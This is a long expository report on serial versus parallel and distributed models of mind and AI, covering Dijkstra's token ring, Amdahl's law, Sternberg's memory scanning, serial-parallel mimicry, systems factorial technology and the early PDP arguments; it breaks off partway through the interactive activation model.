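# Serial and Distributed Architectures in Minds and AI: What the Evidence Shows

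## The four distinctions: timing, control, representation and number of agents

From the 1980s on, many researchers who model the mind stopped describing thought as the work of a single controller taking one step at a time, and began describing it as many simple processes running at once without central control. The evidence may have required this change, or it may have been a fashion rooted in ideals about how firms, markets and societies should work.

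The older picture of the mind, the computational theory, came from the digital computer and treats thinking as a form of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* dates its central role in cognitive science to the 1960s and 1970s. Its best-known rival, connectionism, models thought with networks of neuron-like units. *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind* places connectionism's rise to prominence in the 1980s, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says its proponents wanted to replace formal rules with "the parallel processing of diffuse patterns of neural activity". Connectionism never fully replaced the computational theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still lists as the field's main paradigm. That theory can also cover connectionist models, since networks compute too.

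"Serial and centralised" against "parallel and distributed" looks like one choice, but it runs together four:

- Timing. Processing is serial when operations happen one after another, each starting when the last has finished. It is parallel when operations go on at the same time.
- Control. Control is centralised when one component decides what the others do next. It is decentralised when order arises from components that act on local information, with none in charge.
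- Representation. A local representation gives each item its own dedicated unit or symbol. In a distributed representation a pattern over many units codes an item, and each unit helps to code many items.
- Number of agents. One system may do the work, or several may share it.

In *Mind, Body, World*, a cognitive science textbook, Dawson (2013) examined each of the supposed defining features of classical, computer-inspired theories and argued that none was essential. He gave a historical explanation for how these features came to be associated. John von Neumann's 1945 design for EDVAC, an early computer that kept its program in memory, had a "central control organ" to fetch and execute instructions, and it handled the digits of a number one at a time. Von Neumann wanted as few parts as possible, and the memory then available gave access to only one digit at a time. ENIAC, the machine before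 it, had twenty arithmetic units that could run simultaneously. Once better memory existed, von Neumann's next computer, at Princeton, fetched all forty digits of a number together.

The classical picture of the mind was based on a layout that engineers had chosen for simplicity and cost, not on evidence about people. Habit may have helped keep it in place. Mitchel Resnick wrote in 1994, in a passage Dix reproduces, that people often assume centralised causes where none exist. Even if researchers abandoned the classical picture in the 1980s because of fashion, it had not been adopted for better reasons.

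### Where the distinctions come apart

A machine can be parallel in timing and still have a single controller. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, compared three machine designs, including one with thirty-two arithmetic units under a single stream of instructions. All thirty-two units work at the same time, and the shared instructions determine what they do. The Illiac IV, an early large multiprocessor, followed the same plan. *Historical Perspective*, a chapter on the history of computer architecture, describes the Illiac IV's key idea as one instruction that operates on many data items at once.

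A system can also be serial without central control. Suppose people sit in a circle, and each may speak only while holding a stick, which they then pass to the neighbour on their right. Only one person speaks at a time, so the conversation is serial, but nobody chairs it. Dijkstra described this arrangement precisely in *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973) and published it with formal definitions in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (1974). Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics describe it as a ring with exactly one token, which keeps going round.

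In a small version of Dijkstra's token ring, four machines, numbered 0 to 3, each store a number from 0 to 3. A machine can move only when it has the token. Machines 1, 2 and 3 each have the token when their number differs from their left-hand neighbour's, and they move by copying that neighbour. Machine 0 has the token when its number equals machine 3's, and it moves by adding one to its own number, going back to 0 after 3. If the ring starts at 0, 0, 0, 0, only machine 0 can move, which gives 1, 0, 0, 0. Then only machine 1 can move, which gives 1, 1, 0, 0, and the token keeps travelling round the ring. A faulty start such as 2, 0, 3, 1 creates three tokens, but Dijkstra proved that the extra ones disappear after a finite number of moves. He first used a central "demon" to pick which machine moves next, then showed that the ring works without it, with each machine adjusting at its own speed.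 Machine 0 still needs a different rule, because a ring of identical machines can get stuck in a symmetrical pattern. However, it does not direct the other machines, and it reads only its own number and its left-hand neighbour's.

What counts as a centre depends partly on definition, and Dawson's case is weaker than he suggests. He points out that one could break up the controller of a Turing machine (Alan Turing's 1936 idealisation of a computer) into separate if-then rules, each of which fires when its own condition holds, and he concludes that no central control organ is left. But all those rules consult the same record of the machine's state. Dijkstra regarded such a commonly accessible store as the core of centralised control, and reserved "distributed control" for systems whose components take "local actions" on "local information". This report adopts his stricter usage, so it treats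 the rules as having a centre even though no single component directs them.

The number of agents is a separate distinction. Dawson's example is Attila, a six-legged walking robot by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which was a single agent with no central controller because each leg controlled itself. A swarm of simple robots that clears a nest site by pushing rubble outwards also has no central controller, but it has many agents. The robots work in parallel, while each one goes through its own states in series, from ploughing to colliding to finishing. A team of AI systems under an orchestrator has many agents and a central controller, since the orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to the others and checks or combines their results.

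Representation is the most difficult of the four distinctions because researchers have used "distributed" in several senses. Dawson follows the philosopher Timothy van Gelder, who in 1991 settled on superposition, meaning that the same units store many items at once. Superposition limits capacity; in one well-studied kind of network, N units can hold only about 0.18N separate memories, or about eighteen for a hundred units. It also doesn't separate network models from classical ones, since classical models that describe concepts as bundles of shared features superpose them too. And a network's representations aren't always distributed. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem in 2005 and then disabled its sixteen internal units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the deficit its loss caused.

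A distributed memory may also depend on an outside controller. Dawson and Schopflocher showed in 1992 that a standard network of this type cannot switch between learning and recall by itself, so the programmer has to switch it. Such models leave out this control, though a programmer outside the network differs from a unit inside it that directs the rest.

### Language models as a mixed case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a neural network as many units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, model the effect of the synapses between neurons. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by the weights, adds them up, and sends out a signal that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. In a layered network, all the units in a layer can work at the same time, but a layer cannot start until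 the one below it has finished, so connectionism's standard model is parallel within each layer and serial from layer to layer.

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process all positions of a text at once, layer by layer. One run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The surrounding program adds that token to the text and runs the network again to produce the next. In a network with 60 layers, each pass processes the whole text in parallel through 60 sequential steps. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so if the network writes 100 tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps can reach 100 times 60, or 6,000.

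Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out as text before it answers, and each token it writes adds another pass through the model. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) class a transformer's single pass as parallel and chain of thought as serial, and argue that some problems cannot be solved without serial computation. Whether a language model is serial or parallel therefore depends on whether one means a single pass or a whole chain of thought.

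### Levels of description

A serial machine can run a parallel program, and vice versa. An ordinary processor can simulate a network by computing each unit's new value in turn and applying the values only when all of them are ready, which gives the same result as if the units had changed together. Conversely, a person doing long division works one digit at a time while billions of neurons are active at once.

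The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. An explanation at a higher level need not depend on the details of the levels below. *Marr's Three Levels* gives the example of someone who predicts a computer's answer to a sum without knowing anything about semiconductors.

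In 1985, the psychologist Donald Broadbent granted that memory representations are probably distributed but argued that this was a fact about implementation, on which psychological evidence had no bearing. In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, the connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) replied that he was wrong about both the level and the evidence, since they had stated their model at a third level, distinct from the two he had in mind. They are right wherever two procedures predict different errors or reaction times, but Broadbent's objection holds where the predictions are the same.

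The levels constrain one another a little. Neurons are slow compared with electronic components, so a brain that performed only one operation at a time could not finish complex tasks as quickly as people do. This is a good reason to think the brain's hardware is parallel. It leaves open whether people make deliberate decisions one at a time, and it has no bearing on whether any part of the brain controls the rest.

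### Work, depth and Amdahl's law

Computer scientists describe timing more exactly, using the terms work and depth. The work of a computation is the total number of operations in it. Its depth, or span, is the length of the longest sequence of operations that must happen in order. Princeton University's *Scheduling Parallel Computations* describes depth as the time the computation would take with an infinite number of processors. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, so the work is seven. The depth is also seven if the numbers are added one by one to a running total, but it falls to three, with the same work, if they are added in pairs, then the pair totals are added in pairs, then the last two totals are added.

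Some chains of steps can't be shortened by working in parallel. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Sudoku. In many easy puzzles the blanks can be filled independently, so extra solvers help, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. The two puzzles may take the same total work yet differ greatly in depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another. Liu and colleagues complain that researchers usually hide this difference by reporting computing effort as a single total.

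Amdahl's law turns this into a limit on speed. Let s be the share of a job's running time, on one processor, that has to be serial, and let n be the number of processors. Set the original time to 1. The serial part still takes s, and the rest, 1 − s, divides among the processors, so

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

With s = 0.2 and n = 10, the time falls to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, a speed-up of about 3.6. With n = 100, the speed-up is about 4.8. However many processors are added, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, which is 5.

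Amdahl's original paper has no equations. He observed that "housekeeping", the management of data, had made up about 40 per cent of executed instructions for a decade and seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised installation might halve it but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. These figures give his ceiling of five to seven times the sequential rate. He also estimated that two processors with a shared memory would need 2.2 times the hardware for 1.8 times the performance. The formula has no term for such coordination overhead, so it is best read as an upper limit. It also applies to people. If a fifth of a project must pass through one manager, ten workers will finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one.

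Amdahl's law limits the speed-up for a job of fixed size, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) objected that hardly anyone uses big machines that way. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson's group ran three physics problems with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for those shares. Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021, because the group enlarged the problems and almost all the added work was parallel. The two results are compatible, because more processors let one do a much bigger job in the same time but shorten a given job only as far as its serial part allows. A comparison of architectures has to specify which of these two effects it measures.

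### Three tests for evidence or fashion

The history of the change gives three things to check.

One question is whether the evidence came before the change. New theories in this field often start from something other than evidence. Brooks described his own method as finding an assumption so widely shared that nobody discussed it, negating it, and seeing where that led. *Cognitive Architectures*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, describes connectionism as the same type of rebellion, against the assumption that cognition works like a serial digital computer. A theory that starts this way may well be right, but any support for it must come from later results, which cannot explain why its first adopters took it up.

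Another is discrimination, or whether the evidence could distinguish between the rival models. The standard warning comes from memory experiments in which people take longer to check longer lists. A serial search predicts this, but so does a parallel search that slows down as the list grows. When a serial and a parallel model predict exactly the same data, which is called model mimicry, no amount of that data favours either. Evidence can also discriminate less than readers suppose. Readers took Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book on the limits of neural networks as proof that the whole approach was dead, but, as Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert), they had shown something much weaker, about networks with a single layer.

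The last question is whether proponents conceded when the evidence went against them. The psychologist Donald Norman, whom Dawson quotes, thought the social structure of science discourages concession. Champions of a new approach dwell on the flaws of the old one, while defenders of the old approach play down its difficulties and deny that the new one is original. To concede is to drop or narrow a claim because of a result. Stretching a definition until it covers the rival's findings does not count, and Dawson describes a clear example of this. In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon responded to researchers who said that much skilled action involves no internal symbols. They defined "symbol" so broadly that it included any internal state that stood in the right relation to an object. It is hard to think of an observation that would have counted against their position under that definition.

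## Serial models of thought and the reaction-time evidence, 1956–1995

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the best-known serial model of thought by writing computer programs. In 1956, the Logic Theorist, which they wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw, could prove theorems of symbolic logic. Over the next few years they came to treat such programs as theories of how people solve problems. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they described a person as a system that carries out one elementary process at a time, each lasting tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The system works on a few symbols held in a small short-term memory, and it needs several seconds to store anything new in its much larger long-term memory.

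The model was centralised as well as serial, because a single processor chose each step. Newell and Simon sometimes took the serial part for granted. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, which Normand reads from in the podcast episode *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they described both people and computers as condemned to "serial search of the problem environment" and said the critical question was always what to do next.

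### Puzzles, protocols and the limits of memory

Much of their evidence about people came from puzzles. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each of ten letters stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the solver has to find the other nine. There are 362,880 ways to assign the remaining digits, but people reason from column to column instead of trying them all. Two 5s make 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries into the next column. In the fifth column from the right, O plus E gives O again, which can happen only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and a 1 is carried in. T is already 0, so E is 9, and a 1 carries into the leftmost column. That column is now 5 + G + 1 = R, and G can't be 0, so R is at least 7. R must also be odd, because it comes from adding L to itself plus the 1 carried from the first column. E is already 9, so R is 7 and G is 1.

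Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they worked on problems. They transcribed the recordings, split them into short phrases and charted what the person knew at each point. Then they wrote sets of if-then rules that went through much the same states in much the same order.

The method is good at showing which strategy a person used, but it is poor evidence for serial processing. People can say only one thing at a time, so even parallel processing would produce a sequential transcript. The puzzle also imposes an order, because the deduction that R is 7 depends on E being 9, and a solver with any architecture would have to work out E first. The puzzle has considerable depth, in the sense used in the previous section, and the protocol may reflect that depth more than the solver's design.

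The other evidence for serial models came from memory limits. People can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind, about seven by George Miller's 1956 estimate. A small store restricts how much material a system can work on, but it does not show whether the system works on one item at a time, since several processes could run at once and compete for the same space.

Simon made the claim most strongly at the end of a chapter on the psychology of thinking in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where he wrote that "the evidence is overwhelming that the system is basically serial in its operation". Balzano, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, went back to the first edition during an argument on a programming mailing list and reported that he could find "very little evidence at all" in the chapter. He also objected that the chapter dealt with people solving puzzles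 on their own, which is a narrow basis for a claim about thinking in general.

Balzano is a little harsh, since the chapter does draw on experiments about how long people take to memorise things and how many items they can keep in mind. But those experiments measure capacity, and in the same sentence Simon explains "serial" as the ability to process only a few symbols at a time, rather than one. He had decent evidence that people's capacity is limited, but hardly any that they process symbols one by one.

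### Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment

Timing experiments gave more direct evidence. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) measured how long people take to decide whether a digit was on a short list they have just memorised. Eight students saw lists of one to six different digits, shown one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, they saw a test digit and pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it hadn't. They made errors on 1.3 per cent of trials.

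Each extra digit on the list added 37.9 ms to the average response time, from a base of about 397 ms. Responses therefore took about 435 ms for a one-digit list and about 625 ms for a six-digit list. A straight line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variance in the mean times. In a second experiment, six people kept the same list of one, two or four digits for a whole block of trials, and each extra digit added a nearly identical 38.3 ms.

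Sternberg took the straight line as a sign that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, each comparison taking the same average time. He then asked whether they stop when they find a match. With six digits, someone who stops makes 3.5 comparisons on average before a yes and six before a no, so the line for yes answers should rise about half as steeply. But the two slopes were nearly the same. For lists of two to six digits they differed by 3.1 ms with a standard error of 3.2, and in the second experiment by 1.6 ms with a standard error of 3.0. (Over all list lengths in the first experiment the difference was 9.6 ms, mostly because people were unusually quick to say yes to one-digit lists.) He concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that people check the whole list even after they have found the digit. This could be faster than stopping at a match if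 it took a long time to check, after each comparison, whether a match had occurred.

A slope of 38 ms means 25 to 30 comparisons per second, about four times as fast as people can silently name digits. The students reported silently rehearsing the digits, and Sternberg concluded that this rehearsal was a separate process that kept the list in memory. His result is awkward for anyone who relies on think-aloud protocols, because the rehearsal people noticed was too slow to be the process he had timed.

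Sternberg was also more careful about parallel processing than many who later cited him. He said that a linear increase in reaction time is not conclusive evidence against it. Suppose that all the comparisons start together and the response comes only after the slowest one finishes. If comparison times vary, the slowest of six will usually take longer than the slowest of two, so reaction times rise with list length even though the individual comparisons are no slower.

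A parallel process with independent comparison times can be recognized by how its total time rises as items are added. Suppose each comparison has an exponentially distributed duration averaging 100 ms, so that its chance of finishing in the next instant stays the same however long it has been running. The slowest comparison then takes an average of 100 ms with one item, 150 with two, 183 with three, 208 with four, 228 with five and 245 with six. Each added item increases the time by less than the one before. Sternberg calculated the steepest rise that any such process could produce, and his data rose faster, which ruled out a substantial and natural class of parallel models.

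### How each kind of model mimics the other

His calculation assumed that each comparison runs at the same speed no matter how many others are running. The mathematical psychologist Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, notes that this assumption excluded all limited-capacity parallel models, in which each comparison slows down as the load grows. Richard Atkinson, James Holmgren and James Juola had published a parallel model that mimicked serial search in 1969, and Townsend showed in 1971 and 1972 that serial and parallel models could each reproduce the other's effect of list length.

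A limited-capacity model that starts all comparisons at once can produce the linear increase in reaction time that Sternberg found. Suppose the mind has enough processing power to finish one comparison every 38 ms on average and always divides that power equally among the unfinished items. With six items, each runs at a sixth of full speed, and the first finishes after 38 ms on average. The remaining five then share the same total power, so another finishes on average 38 ms later, and so on until all six are done after an average of 228 ms. Each additional item therefore adds 38 ms to the average total, which matches Sternberg's slope.

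A serial model can also imitate a parallel one. Suppose two items, A and B, are processed in parallel with independent exponential times, each at a rate of 10 per second, or 100 ms on average. While both are running, their combined rate is 20 per second, so the first to finish takes 50 ms on average. The other then takes another 100 ms on average, because exponential times have no memory and the work already done on it makes no difference. The average total is 150 ms.

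Now take a serial system that chooses A or B at random, processes it at 20 per second, and only then starts the other, at 10 per second. Its stages also average 50 ms and 100 ms. The agreement goes well beyond the averages. In both systems, with t in seconds,

P(both items finished by t) = 1 − 2e^(−10t) + e^(−20t).

In the parallel system, the probability that both items have finished by time t is the probability that one has finished, 1 − e^(−10t), squared. In the serial system, adding the durations of the two stages gives the same probability. By 150 ms, both items have finished on about 60 per cent of trials in either system. Each item is also equally likely to finish first in both systems, so more trials of this type could not distinguish them.

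The serial system can seem contrived, because it has to work at half speed on whichever item it takes second. That may be a good reason to consider the parallel model more plausible, but the reaction times fit both equally well. Townsend in 1976 and Dirk Vorberg in 1977 published theorems that extended the equivalence to wide classes of models. Townsend adds that only the mathematical descriptions are equivalent. A parallel machine built of wires or neurons still works differently from a serial one, and a different experiment might reveal the difference.

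Researchers kept drawing the old inference after these proofs appeared. Townsend found that in the 1970s and 1980s they often mentioned the problem briefly and then called their results serial anyway, arguing that this was simpler. He replied that simplicity is hard to measure, and that people who treat processing "as if" it were serial soon come to believe that it is. *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Critical Statistics* (2018) reports that some researchers still take a straight-line increase in reaction time to exclude all parallel models. *Searching Short-Term Memory*, a chapter of a university laboratory manual, gives the reaction time as 400 ms plus 38 ms per item and tells students that Sternberg found the search to be serial.

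### Tests that point one way

Mimicry between serial and parallel models is a problem mainly when reaction times rise with the number of items. Such a rise is weak evidence for anything beyond limited capacity. Flat reaction times are strong evidence for parallel processing, because a serial system could produce them only by speeding up every comparison in exact proportion to the number of items, which few people would believe.

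Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin found both patterns in 1977, when they had people search for several memorised items among others. According to *Cognitive Architectures*, a larger load worsened performance when an item could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, and practice did not help. When targets were always targets, people improved with practice and the load stopped affecting them. Schneider and Shiffrin distinguished automatic processes, which need little attention, from controlled ones, which are slow and demanding. Townsend thought it simpler to suppose that practice removes a parallel system's limits than that it replaces one architecture with another. His explanation is plausible on these data, and it would mean that controlled processes need not be serial.

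The Stroop effect is weaker evidence for parallel processing than its reputation suggests. In 1935 John Ridley Stroop asked people to name the ink colours of words such as "red" printed in blue, and found that they took 50 seconds longer than they did with coloured squares. *Cognitive Architectures* treats this as showing that people process the word and the colour at the same time. But a serial system that automatically read the word first would also be delayed.

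Experiments that measure accuracy are better at distinguishing serial from parallel processing, because they can limit the time available. In one design, people see five items together for 200 ms, or five items one after another for 200 ms each. A serial system gets only about 40 ms per item in the simultaneous display and should make more mistakes there, while a parallel system gets 200 ms per item in both. Charles Eriksen and Terry Spencer in 1969, and Shiffrin and Gerald Gardner in 1972, found results favouring parallel processing. Townsend's group instead compared a 200 ms display of all five items with 40 ms for each item in turn, and its results also favoured parallel processing.

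These results came a decade or more before connectionism's rise, so anyone who gave up serial models of perception in the 1980s had evidence for doing so. But that evidence concerned recognising simple items in brief displays, not reasoning, which was the subject of Newell and Simon's claim.

### Systems factorial technology

Sternberg provided the starting point for a more general test in 1969, when he proposed keeping the number of items fixed and changing how long particular processes take. If two stages run one after the other, and one manipulation slows only the first while another slows only the second, the two delays should add up. He assumed that stages were serial, however, so when the delays did not add up, he concluded that both manipulations had affected the same stage and never that the processes ran in parallel.

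Over the next quarter of a century Townsend, Richard Schweickert and others worked out what parallel and mixed systems predict when an experimenter slows their parts separately. Townsend and Georgie Nozawa brought the results together in 1995 as systems factorial technology. *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes* describes its smallest design with a memory search. The list has two items and the test item is on neither position, so the person has to check both before saying no. Each remembered item is either very unlike the test item, which makes it quick to reject (H), or similar to it, which makes it slow (L). That gives four conditions, and the experimenter combines their mean reaction times in the mean interaction contrast:

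MIC = RT(LL) − RT(LH) − RT(HL) + RT(HH).

The table shows this for comparisons whose times are independent and exponentially distributed, averaging 120 ms when slow and 60 ms when fast. Times are in milliseconds and exclude the constant time for seeing and responding, which cancels out. A person can stop after one item only in some tasks, such as those where either of two targets is enough for a yes.

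| Arrangement | LL | LH | HL | HH | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, finishes both items | 240 | 180 | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Serial, random order, stops after one item | 120 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Parallel, waits for both items | 180 | 140 | 140 | 90 | −10 |
| Parallel, stops at the faster item | 60 | 40 | 40 | 30 | +10 |

A parallel system that waits for both items has a negative contrast because the slower item sets the response time. Slowing one item adds 50 ms if the other is fast, but only 40 ms if the other is slow, because a slow item would often have caused a wait anyway. A system that stops at the faster item has a positive contrast. Slowing one item adds only 10 ms if the other is fast, because the fast item often finishes first, and 20 ms if the other is slow. A coactive system, which pools the evidence from both items into a single total before it decides, can also produce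 a positive contrast. If the task forces people to finish both items and the contrast is still positive, Townsend takes this as support for an architecture that is neither serial nor parallel in the ordinary sense.

The mean contrast cannot separate the two serial arrangements, so researchers also compute the same combination at every moment t, using S(t), the share of responses that have not yet happened. This survivor interaction contrast stays at zero for a serial system that stops after one item. For a serial system that finishes both, it dips below zero and then rises above it, with equal areas on each side. Its shape also helps to separate coactive systems from parallel ones that stop at the faster item. These tests do not assume that processing times follow an exponential or any other particular distribution. Because the number of items never changes, a limited-capacity parallel model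 cannot produce the serial result by slowing down as the list gets longer.

The method's main assumption is selective influence, which *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Standard Two-Process Serial Models* (2017) describes as perhaps the most widely used restriction in this field. Each manipulation must affect only its own process. If a hard first item also reduces the effort given to the second, the contrast can no longer be interpreted. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* adds that researchers can check whether responses are fastest in the HH condition, slowest in LL and in between in the other two. The standard theorems also assume that the two processing times are statistically independent, as *The Abelian group structure of full factorial designs* states, although Townsend and Schweickert extended some of the results to dependent processes.

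A contrast of zero needs careful interpretation. *Small is beautiful* explains that in a network with both serial and parallel parts, the effects of two manipulations add up only if both affected stages lie on the critical path, the chain of stages that determines the total time. Those two stages can be in series while many other processes run in parallel with them. Sample size also matters. Serial processing predicts a contrast of zero, and the parallel effects in the table are only 10 ms, so an experiment with too few trials would miss them and appear to support serial processing. Townsend raised this doubt about a number of the studies that had reported additive effects.

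### What the capacity coefficient adds

Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, name three properties that researchers have often confused with architecture: when the system stops, whether its processes affect one another, and how its speed changes with load. The capacity coefficient measures the last of these. It compares reaction times to two targets shown together with reaction times to each alone, in a task where either is enough for a response:

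C(t) = H_AB(t) / [H_A(t) + H_B(t)], where H(t) = −ln S(t).

The capacity coefficient is calculated from H(t), the total finishing rate that has built up by time t. A coefficient of 1 means that adding a second target does not affect the processing of the first. *Effects of Aging and Distractors on Detection of Redundant Visual Targets* interprets values below 1 as limited capacity and values above 1 as super-capacity, in which the targets speed each other's processing.

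In the two-item example, suppose each target alone finishes at a rate of 10 per second. If the two run independently in parallel, the rate for the first to finish is 20 per second, and C is 20/(10 + 10), or 1. A serial system works on one target at a time at 10 per second, so C is 0.5. But a parallel system that splits a fixed capacity, giving each target 5 per second, also has a total rate of 10 per second, so its C is 0.5 too. A low coefficient alone, like Sternberg's straight line, is therefore consistent with both serial and limited-capacity parallel processing, and it has to be read together with the contrasts.

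*Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding*, a recent paper, reports capacity coefficients for people looking at displays of several happy or angry faces. Every participant's coefficient was below 1 throughout the time range, mostly below 0.5, and each differed from the unlimited parallel benchmark by more than 41 standard errors. This is overwhelming evidence against the unlimited parallel model, but it is consistent with either a serial system or a parallel one in which the faces inhibit each other. In another of the paper's tasks, which involved averaging, the coefficients showed super-capacity, so the result depended on what people were doing with the displays.

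The results of other applications also depend on the task. *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups* applied the factorial design to elements that look like a group because they are close together or alike, and concluded in favour of serial processing. With pairs of written words, a second target speeds up judgements of colour, which the standard serial model cannot explain. It slows down judgements of meaning, which fits either the standard serial model or some parallel models with limited capacity.

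Researchers first applied the factorial method to Sternberg's own task in the early 2000s. On trials where the test item was absent, some people appeared to compare items purely serially and others purely in parallel, and the timing of the stimuli also affected the results. Sternberg had fitted his line to averages over eight people, although he found some sign that their slopes differed, so the line may not describe the process in any one of them. Defenders of serial scanning reply that small changes in procedure can produce results that resemble the original ones but differ in detail, so a parallel result from a modified version need not overturn the first. That is fair, but it narrows the claim from human memory to one laboratory procedure.

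### Which serial claims had been tested

Limited capacity held up in all of these tests, since rising reaction times show it whatever process produces them. Serial processing held up for some tasks and some people. Snodgrass and Townsend found in 1980 that people seemed to fall back on it when matching complex patterns, whereas simpler patterns had given signs of parallel processing in 1974. Sternberg's equal slopes are still evidence that people check the whole list, but they don't show that people check it one item at a time. The limited-capacity parallel model above also finishes every item and would give equal slopes for yes and no. If that model stopped at the match, its yes slope would be about half as steep as its no slope, as in a serial search that stops at the match.

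By 1995, no factorial reaction-time experiment had tested Newell and Simon's larger claim that the whole system runs one elementary process at a time. Such experiments need two processes that an experimenter can slow down separately, and they work on responses that take about a second or less. A person may spend many minutes on DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, and nobody knows how to slow one of the underlying processes without disturbing the rest. The psychological refractory period, the delay in answering the second of two signals that arrive close together, provides a closer test. Reaction times also cannot explain why Newell and Simon first chose a serial model. They had the Logic Theorist ten years before Sternberg published his slopes, and it ran on a computer that executed one instruction at a time.

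The reaction-time evidence also did not test for central control. A serial search might run without a controller, each comparison triggering the next as the machines in Dijkstra's ring do, while a parallel search might have a single controller that divides capacity among the items. Both would fit Sternberg's data. The later contrasts and coefficients measure timing, stopping and capacity, so they could not distinguish a controlled search from an uncontrolled one either.

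## Parallel distributed processing and the case for it, 1981–1988

In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that became the standard statement of connectionism and gave it a second name, PDP. Their models consist of many simple units that raise each other's activity with excitatory signals and lower it with inhibitory ones. Thomas and McClelland (2007) recall that some theorists dismissed connectionism as a mere implementation of existing theories, while others saw it as a possible replacement for the classical theory of mind.

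In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton said they were drawn to these models partly because they resemble the brain, but more because people use many weak clues at once. In "I saw the sheep grazing in the field", readers take the sheep to be grazing, while in "I saw the grand canyon flying to New York" they take the speaker to be flying. Grammar allows either reading of both sentences, so readers must also use meaning to work out the structure. A serial machine needs extra time for each extra clue, yet people get faster when they have more clues to use.

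The volumes contain several arguments, and their support varies a good deal.

| Argument | Support in 1986 |
|---|---|
| Neurons are too slow for long chains of steps | Measurement, plus arithmetic |
| Context helps people identify letters | Measurement, and a simulation that fits it |
| Memory works from partial or faulty cues | Everyday observation, and a simulation |
| Damage reduces performance gradually | Observation of patients, and a simulation |
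| Rule-like behaviour needs no stored rules | Simulation |
| No central executive directs processing | Loose analogy with the brain |

### The hundred-step argument

Feldman and Ballard complained in 1982 that cognitive scientists had based their models almost entirely on conventional serial computers. Their best-known argument is based on the speed of neurons. According to *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, and a neuron needs a few milliseconds per basic operation. At 5 ms per step, there is time for only 100 sequential steps, while the best AI programs for such tasks needed millions.

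The hundred-step limit applies only to operations performed in sequence. Rumelhart (1986) put the number of neurons at between 10 and 100 billion, so a hundred steps could still include trillions of separate operations. He added that if each cortical neuron connects to 1,000 others, every neuron could be within about four connections of any other, because 1,000 to the fourth power exceeds the total number of neurons.

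The conclusion holds even if either measurement is several times too high or too low. But it applies to programs with millions of steps, and the serial theories in the previous section proposed far fewer. Newell and Simon's elementary processes took tens or hundreds of milliseconds each, so only a few fit in half a second. Each of Sternberg's 38 ms comparisons allows seven or eight neural steps, and a serial scan of six digits would use about 46 of the hundred.

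In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied to the hundred-step argument. They said that the absolute speed of a process depends on the hardware it runs on. The hundred-step limit therefore shows that brains do not carry out mental operations the way electronic computers carry out instructions, but it does not show what those operations are. Thousands of neurons could work in parallel to perform one step of symbol manipulation, and a symbolic system could also perform several such steps at once.

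They were right that the limit cannot be used to decide between symbols and networks, but it does constrain psychology. Rumelhart treated it as a reason to doubt any algorithm that needs more than about one serial step per millisecond. Every mental step takes at least one neural step, so a theory on which recognising a face takes a thousand dependent steps is wrong, whatever those steps consist of.

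### Interactive activation, step by step

The argument from context was most closely tied to laboratory data. In 1969 Gerald Reicher briefly showed people a word such as WORK, covered it with a mask, and asked whether the last letter had been D or K. Both WORD and WORK are words, so knowing English did not help them guess. People were still roughly ten percentage points more accurate than when they had seen the K alone. This word-superiority effect is puzzling if readers have to identify the letters before they can identify the word.

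McClelland and Rumelhart's interactive activation model of 1981 has units for the strokes that make up letters, units for letters, and units for words. Each of the four positions in a word has its own set of stroke and letter units. Units that agree excite each other, so W in first position excites WORK and WORK excites W. Units that conflict inhibit each other, as any two words do. On every cycle a unit's activation, a, changes by

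n(M − a) − d(a − r),

where n is its net input, M its maximum, r its resting level and d its rate of decay. Gureckis, in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a draft textbook chapter, gives this rule for the closely related model described below. When n is negative, it multiplies the unit's distance from its minimum instead.

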